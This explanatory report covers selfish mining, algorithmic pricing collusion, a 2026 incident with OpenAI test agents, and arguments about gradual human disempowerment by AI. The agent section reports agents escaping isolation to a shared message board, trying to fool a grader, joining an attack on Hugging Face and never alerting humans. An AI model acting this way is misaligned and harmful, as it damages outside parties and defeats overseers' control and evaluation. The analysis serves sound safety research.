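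If two versions of the record exist, miners are supposed to extend the longer one. To undo a payment, an attacker therefore has to build a different version that starts before the payment and make it longer than the real one. If the attacker has a share *q* of the computing power, with *q* below one half, and starts *n* blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is (*q*/(1 − *q*))ⁿ. With six blocks to make up, the chance is about 0.6% for an attacker with 30% of the power and about one in 500,000 for an attacker with 10%. An attacker with more than half is certain to succeed eventually.

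An honest majority of computing power therefore protects old payments against a minority, whatever its motives. This majority can be smaller than the two thirds needed in the Byzantine generals problem, but the miners' agreement is never quite final. The rest of the guarantee depends on why the majority is honest, and miners who want to earn as much as possible may have a reason to cheat.

*Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a group of miners can earn more than its fair share by *selfish mining*. When the group finds a block, it keeps the block secret and starts work on the next one, while everyone else is still trying to extend the old record. If the group finds a second block before the others find one, it can wait until they do and then publish both of its own. Its version of the record is longer, so the others' work on their block is wasted.

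The group risks losing its lead if the other miners find a block while it is only one ahead. It then publishes its block immediately, and the two versions are tied until somebody finds the next block. The size the group needs to profit depends on which version the other miners build on during a tie.

| Other miners who extend the group's version in a tie | Share of computing power above which selfish mining pays |
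|---|---|
| None | One third |
| Half | One quarter |
| All | Any share |

In the first row, a group with 40% of the mining power gets about 48% of the blocks, but a group with 25% gets only about 20%. Eyal and Sirer proposed a change to Bitcoin's rules that would protect it against groups with less than a quarter of the power. Miners would choose at random between tied versions of the blockchain, so about half of them would extend the group's version. Eyal and Sirer warned that without this change, a group of any size could profit, and other miners would then want to join it until it had a majority.

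*Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024) notes that a group engaged in selfish mining gains nothing until the network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles. Before that, the group wastes some of its own blocks as well as other people's, so its share of the blocks can rise but the total number falls. A larger share means more coins an hour only after the network makes the puzzles easier.

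### The campaign against Monero

In August 2025, a blockchain project called Qubic directed its miners to mine Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, and announced a "51% takeover". It said it was selling the Monero it earned to buy back its own tokens and pay its miners bonuses. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks by combining several sources, including keys that Qubic later disclosed.

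Qubic found 23.4% of the blocks over the whole period. Its share approached or briefly passed 50% in a few individual hours, but never reached 51% over a full day or week. It still caused miners to lose many more blocks to competing versions of the record, and those versions often differed by several blocks instead of one.

The campaign earned Qubic no more than honest mining would have. Lee and Kim found that Qubic didn't consistently follow the most profitable strategy, and it sometimes wasted effort by mining two competing blocks of its own. Monero's users also monitored Qubic's network and published some of its secret blocks when they could reconstruct them.

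Qubic had its own token to promote, and a takeover of a better-known currency made good publicity. A model in which miners care only about mining rewards leaves out these motives and would predict that Qubic would give up selfish mining. Lee and Kim mention an earlier idea, the *Goldfinger attack*, in which the attacker profits from damage to the currency itself, but they don't establish that this was Qubic's aim. Still, a rule that makes cheating unprofitable only deters members whose profits come from inside the system.

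Attackers have gained an actual majority of the computing power on other small networks. In August 2020, somebody repeatedly rewrote thousands of blocks of Ethereum Classic, apparently with rented computing power. An honest majority is much less reassuring when attackers can rent power, because they don't have to persuade any existing miner to change sides.

### Why larger networks have been safer

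*Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (2015) noted that nobody had observed selfish mining on Bitcoin, which was by far the largest such network. Size probably helps, because it raises the cost of controlling a majority of the computing power. If miners roughly break even, an hour of the whole network's computing power costs about as much as the coins they earn in that hour. Matching the power of a network that pays its miners $1 million an hour would then cost about a thousand times as much as matching one that pays $1,000, assuming an attacker could rent that much power.

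The type of mining equipment may also matter. People can mine Monero on ordinary computer processors, which they can easily switch to and from other work. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that are nearly useless for anything else. An attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would make those machines almost worthless, so their owners have a selfish reason to protect Bitcoin. That loss would not deter an attacker who wanted Bitcoin to fail and could afford it.

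It is hard to tell how much each of these explanations contributes. Bitcoin's miners may also have held back because selfish mining takes time to become profitable, because other miners would notice the wasted blocks, or because some of them prefer to follow the rules. All of these would produce the same uneventful record. Comparing networks doesn't separate the explanations either, since attackers choose weak targets, and a currency that people abandoned after an early attack may leave little to study.

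## What deployed pricing algorithms and AI agents have done

Since August 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change to a government office as it happens, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel nearby. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these records from 2016 to 2018 to test whether pricing software raises prices in a real market. Software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to the stations in 2017.

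Nobody published a list of the stations that used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They measured how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these shifted abruptly within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

Stations that adopted the software may also have had better managers, who could have raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) anyway. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters often helps pay for new technology. This accounts for differences between individual managers, but not for anything else a brand changed at the same time. The table shows how margins changed.

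| Stations in the local market | Stations that adopted | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No clear change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | +38% |

When both stations adopted, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. The estimated rise in margins has varied between versions of the study. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, gives an older figure of 28%. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise a later version that used four signs of adoption and classed only about 20% of stations as adopters. In that version, margins rose by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations if all of them adopted. In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) still found that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

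### Why both stations may need the software

Suppose a station undercuts its rival at the start of a 16-hour day. It earns an extra €50 an hour until the rival matches the cut, and then both earn €10 an hour less than before the cut for the rest of the day. If the rival takes ten hours to respond, undercutting gains the station €440. If the rival responds after one hour, the station loses €100. Neither station gains by undercutting when both respond this quickly, but if only one does, it can still profit by undercutting the slower one, so the high price doesn't last.

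The stations' behaviour fits this explanation. After both had adopted the software, a station was more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. Margins began to increase only about a year later, which suggests that the programs had to learn not to undercut. If the software had raised margins simply by forecasting demand better, it would probably have raised them at stations without local rivals too.

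The owners presumably wanted profit both before and after they bought the software, so the result changed without any change in their motives. One station without the software was enough to keep margins at their old level, whereas one short-sighted seller in the simulated markets described earlier removed only about half of the extra markup.

Having one rival without the pricing software may not protect customers from higher prices in every market. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) uses data from online retailers to build a model in which one firm's faster pricing technology can raise every firm's prices.

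It is also unclear whether the result depended on the German stations using the same software. The researchers couldn't see which program each station ran, although Harrington (2024) notes that stations in Germany widely adopted one developer's product. Rivals that share a supplier could coordinate through it, and one update could change how they all set prices. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities find out which stations use which software. In the United States, more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of helping landlords to coordinate, but these accusations are weak evidence that it did.

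There is little recent field evidence. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "substantial", but the studies it lists date from 2024 or earlier. They include the German and online-retail studies and one that found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with collusion. The German data end in 2018, so they can't show how LLM agents would set petrol prices.

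### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages where others could read them, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

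This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 of the agents' records, including written reasoning.

Many of the agents had an impossible task. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

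The agents had already worked out how to get the right answers by cheating. But they believed that a grader would read their records and reject any answer they hadn't obtained as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool it. No such grader existed, so they could have passed by submitting those answers. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring system or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. The scoring system seemed to be the main motive for about 60. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions. On either account, they wanted to pass the test and were willing to break into another company's systems to do it.

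Some agents also took risks for the group by running experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could give the others useful information. This may have been altruism, but some of these agents believed they had already lost their chance to pass, so they may have thought they were giving up little. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, argue that the public evidence can't easily separate concern for the group from cooperation that serves an agent's own goals. Giving two copies of an agent opposing rewards would be one way to tell them apart. An agent that cared about the group should still help its copy, while one that helped only because their goals matched should stop.

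### The agents that objected

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe a few exceptions.

- One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part.
- Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but otherwise continued.
- A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

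Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to report, and they didn't look for a way.

The veto seems to have prevented the email, but none of the objections stopped the attack. It wound down after most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because of some outside process. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

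On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent's first success. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Like the rioters in Granovetter's crowd, some agents may have joined because others had. The attack had also begun to look more useful, so imitation is only part of the explanation.

Replacing the agents did not stop the behaviour either. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, before it started these tests, and new agents built another within about a day of starting work. The main model had trained during a period when agents had such a board, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication. The tendency seems to have been in the model itself, so every new copy had it. In the experiments on collusion in AI teams, by contrast, new agents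 without the old ones' memories obeyed the rules once collusion was no longer rewarded.

### Seven copies of one voter

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters for any rule that tolerates only a limited number of deviant members, such as a majority vote or the Byzantine generals' protocol.

The vote at the start of this report had seven members, each with a one-in-ten chance of deviating. The bad option won about 0.3% of the time if members deviated independently and 10% of the time if they deviated together. Most of the 0.3% comes from cases where exactly four members deviate. There are 35 ways to choose those four, so the chance is 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or about 0.26%.

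Real copies probably fall somewhere between deviating independently and always deviating together. In the next table, a single draw sometimes decides whether all the members deviate, and otherwise each member deviates independently.

| How often all members share one draw | Majority deviates, 7 members | Majority deviates, 21 members |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.3% | 0.0001% |
| One time in ten | 1.2% | 1.0% |
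| Half the time | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

Adding independent members makes the vote much safer, but even occasional shared changes remove nearly all of that benefit. With 21 members, the risk rises from about one in 740,000 to one in a hundred if all of them share a single draw one time in ten.

A year before the incident, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, a problem they call "monoculture collapse". Copies of the same model still face different situations, and most of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's test never used the board. Copies may therefore behave well on ordinary tasks but deviate together when a task is impossible, which a test with only ordinary tasks would miss.

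A vote among the agents on the board would almost certainly not have prevented the attack, because over 90% of the 533 agents active during it joined in. Even if all the others had objected, a random committee of seven would have had a majority against the attack at most 0.3% of the time. Letting any one committee member veto the plan could have worked up to about half the time, provided that the agents obeyed the veto. But agents did not always give one another a fair chance to object. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

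Shared tendencies are also easier to correct, because one correction can reach every copy. In early experiments, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems in this test when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. This doesn't show that the same instructions would restrain an agent that finds hundreds of others already taking part in an attack.

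### What outsiders can infer

One incident shows that something can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does. If OpenAI had run 20 comparable tests and only this one had gone wrong, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Outsiders don't know how many comparable tests there were, and they are more likely to hear about an attack with an outside victim than about a group of agents that behaved well.

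OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed several unusual conditions at once. That may be true of the attack, but the unauthorised communication was not unusual. OpenAI's report also describes agents using message boards during training in May and in another test in late June.

The records are also private. OpenAI chose which data to share and could remove confidential details from the findings. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They could not run the main model themselves. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of it had joined the attack, and they warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to trace such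 behaviour to its causes in training. This investigation did not cover that question, so the evidence that training explains the behaviour comes from OpenAI's own analysis.

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that real markets lack clear standards for detecting algorithmic collusion, and that confidentiality often leaves gaps in the data. Germany's public price records avoid some of these gaps. But Clark and Ershov point out that the same records let pricing software track every rival's prices and learn from them, so collusion may be unusually easy in the market with the best evidence.

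## Whether institutions keep serving people when AI does the work

Germany's petrol stations may have overcharged drivers, but they still had to sell fuel that drivers wanted, and most drivers could pay for it because they had jobs. If AI did nearly all the work, companies and governments might no longer need people as workers, customers or taxpayers. Nobody can run an experiment on a change this large, so the case for worrying about it rests on argument, history and a few models.

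### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes RAAPs, which are processes that tend to play out no matter which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who is at the front. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

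He thinks a feedback loop usually keeps such a process on course. In his main story, the "production web", that loop is competition between companies.

1. Companies buy AI tools that recommend business decisions, and managers find that the tools can do nearly all of their work.
2. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the rest feel strong pressure to automate too.
3. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else.
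4. Software and robots replace almost all of their workers, who get generous retirement packages.
5. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what they are doing, and it is hard to take them to court because consumers seem to be doing well.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' aims don't include human survival, but can no longer shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

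Critch retells the story in other versions that end the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose their importance.

These versions change who does what and when, but not what the AI systems aim at. The companies' real objectives are always the ones that training instilled because they made businesses productive. So the stories illustrate a process that continues when its members change, without establishing that it would survive a change in their motives. Critch recommends working on both motives and competition. One reader who admired the essay doubted that companies would automate so relentlessly, since large ones can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object.

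Critch stresses that such processes can also do good. His examples include a proposal for private regulators that compete to find the best ways of controlling AI, and organisations that stay safe through routines that don't depend on who is on duty. The double auction is arguably another example.

### Whether loyal assistants would stop it

In the comments on the essay, Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), objected that the story depends on AI systems failing their owners. Christiano asked why a company would maximise production if its shareholders wanted something else. A loyal AI manager would warn the board about where things were heading and work to secure food and oxygen if they ran short.

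Christiano had also described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019), but he attributed it to a failure to make AI systems try to do what their users want. Soon after Critch's essay, he posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* and said it was similar to Critch's in many ways.

Critch replied that loyalty is a matter of degree. He imagined AI managers that check in with their boards at first. The boards tell them to stop because it slows the company down, even when the managers warn that they will then serve the boards less well. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but they can't agree to do so, partly because competition law may forbid it. Christiano answered that a manager that keeps the board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment.

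Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. A manager that faithfully maximizes the share price could therefore harm every shareholder.

Much of the disagreement was about what it would cost to keep looking after people. Christiano imagined an economy where owners reinvest 99% of their income on average, but one owner reinvests only 95%. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income reinvested, the fall is smaller, as the table shows.

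| Income reinvested | Owner's share of the economy, compared with the start | Growth in the owner's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 10,000-fold |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 100-fold |

An owner that spends half its income on people loses nearly all its influence but still becomes 100 times richer. It can enjoy that wealth only if more powerful owners respect its property. Christiano agreed that war and insecure property were the most obvious ways this kind of competition could do harm.

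Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring them might give a decisive advantage early on. He argued that a business culture focused only on power could spread within one country too subtly to alarm its leaders, and that rival countries would then copy it. Christiano asked why that culture would win, since people who care about others can invest too. Critch and Christiano did not settle the question.

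Carl Shulman, another commenter, expected governments to step in. He argued that the leading powers are few enough to strike a bargain and have invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than avoiding extinction. He also expected loyal AI advisers to warn them of the danger. Critch's personal guess was still at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would race to give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

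Some earlier findings bear on this dispute. Agents loyal to different users still defect in a prisoner's dilemma, as Critch's argument requires, but contracts brought selfish agents much closer to full cooperation, so loyal AI managers might also negotiate agreements to cooperate. None of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face alerted a human, though Christiano could fairly reply that they weren't well aligned. Ely and Szentes's model also supports him, since the trouble there begins with mutant machines that don't serve their owners.

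### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue from six premises that people could lose control even if each AI system followed its instructions.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need their work and thought.
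3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or affect what happens, and might not survive.

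The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Smith's baker feeds his customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. An AI worker doesn't need bread, so an economy of AI workers could keep growing while it produced less and less for people. A kind employer would find this hard to prevent, because competition for profit would favour rivals that automated.

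They make a similar argument about culture. Beliefs that badly harmed a community have tended to disappear with it, but AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs whatever happened to people. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, and their writing became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in another company's model. This is weak evidence, since Sydney did little harm and spread largely because people found it interesting.

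The fifth premise is meant to answer the obvious proposal to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people could afford bread again but would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes.

### States that live on oil

In a *rentier state*, the government gets most of its money from sources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as their main evidence of what happens when governments need their citizens less. People who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

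Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only around the 1970s, when many governments took control of it from foreign companies. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy could depend heavily on whether its profits go to governments or to private owners.

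Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. That is encouraging for established democracies, but most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government hardly needs its people. Even the most autocratic oil states need human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. AI could replace them too, so the comparison with oil may understate the danger from AI.

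Some of the other historical evidence is also ambiguous. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments built schools partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. But Agustina Paglayan, whose study they cite, argues that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil conflict to teach obedience. So governments that need their people may control them instead of serving them.

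Pensioners are a possible counterexample. Most of them do little paid work, yet many democracies spend heavily on them, presumably in part because they vote. This suggests votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners have working relatives, and today's workers expect to retire, so pensioners are less isolated than a whole population without work would be.

### Owners, voters and small groups

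One objection is that people would still own the machines. If everyone held shares in AI companies, profits could replace wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. But many of those families stayed rich for generations after losing power.

This resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but decide less and less. The owner in the last row of the table is an example, with 100 times its original wealth but a hundredth of its original share. *Absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, becomes more likely if AI companies outbid them for land and energy. People who own no shares, and countries with no AI companies, would be much more exposed to this than existing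 shareholders.

Voters would also keep the legal power to tax and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Ministers already rely on civil servants for much of this, but civil servants are citizens who live under the same laws.

AI could also strengthen oversight. Few voters can read a thousand-page bill, but an AI assistant could read it for them and explain how it would affect them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that represent people's interests. *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, describes American and Chinese AI systems designing a new AI to enforce a treaty between the two countries. These ideas all depend on AI being loyal to the people it represents, the condition Christiano began with. Even a loyal delegate might not help much if other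 AI systems had already shaped what its owner wanted.

Other critics think it more likely that a few people will take control. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup now requires. Their argument also starts from the idea that being needed gives people power. But after such a coup, nearly everything would depend on the motives of the person in charge, whereas the production web leads to much the same result whoever takes part.

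The remedies for these two dangers can conflict. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) recommends giving many people and companies their own powerful AI, which makes a coup harder. But this also creates more competitors, and competition drives Critch's process. A single authority could limit the competition, but anyone who wanted to seize power would have a reason to take it over. Rules that bind all the competitors without giving one of them control would avoid both problems, if the competitors could agree on the rules and check that everyone complied.

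### Measuring who has influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements that could test their argument. For the economy, these include AI's share of output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The last two would also help test Critch's prediction that boards will stop checking what their AI managers do. For culture, they suggest measuring how much popular content AI produces, and for politics, how complex laws become and how far elections and other democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

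A better test of the argument than a fall in labour's share of income would be whether governments become less responsive to voters as they depend less on taxes from wages. Critics could accept that labour's share has fallen and still expect votes and ownership to protect people. Researchers could compare countries where dependence on wage taxes falls at different speeds. However, if the effect is real, the clearest evidence will come from countries whose citizens have already lost much of their power to respond to it.
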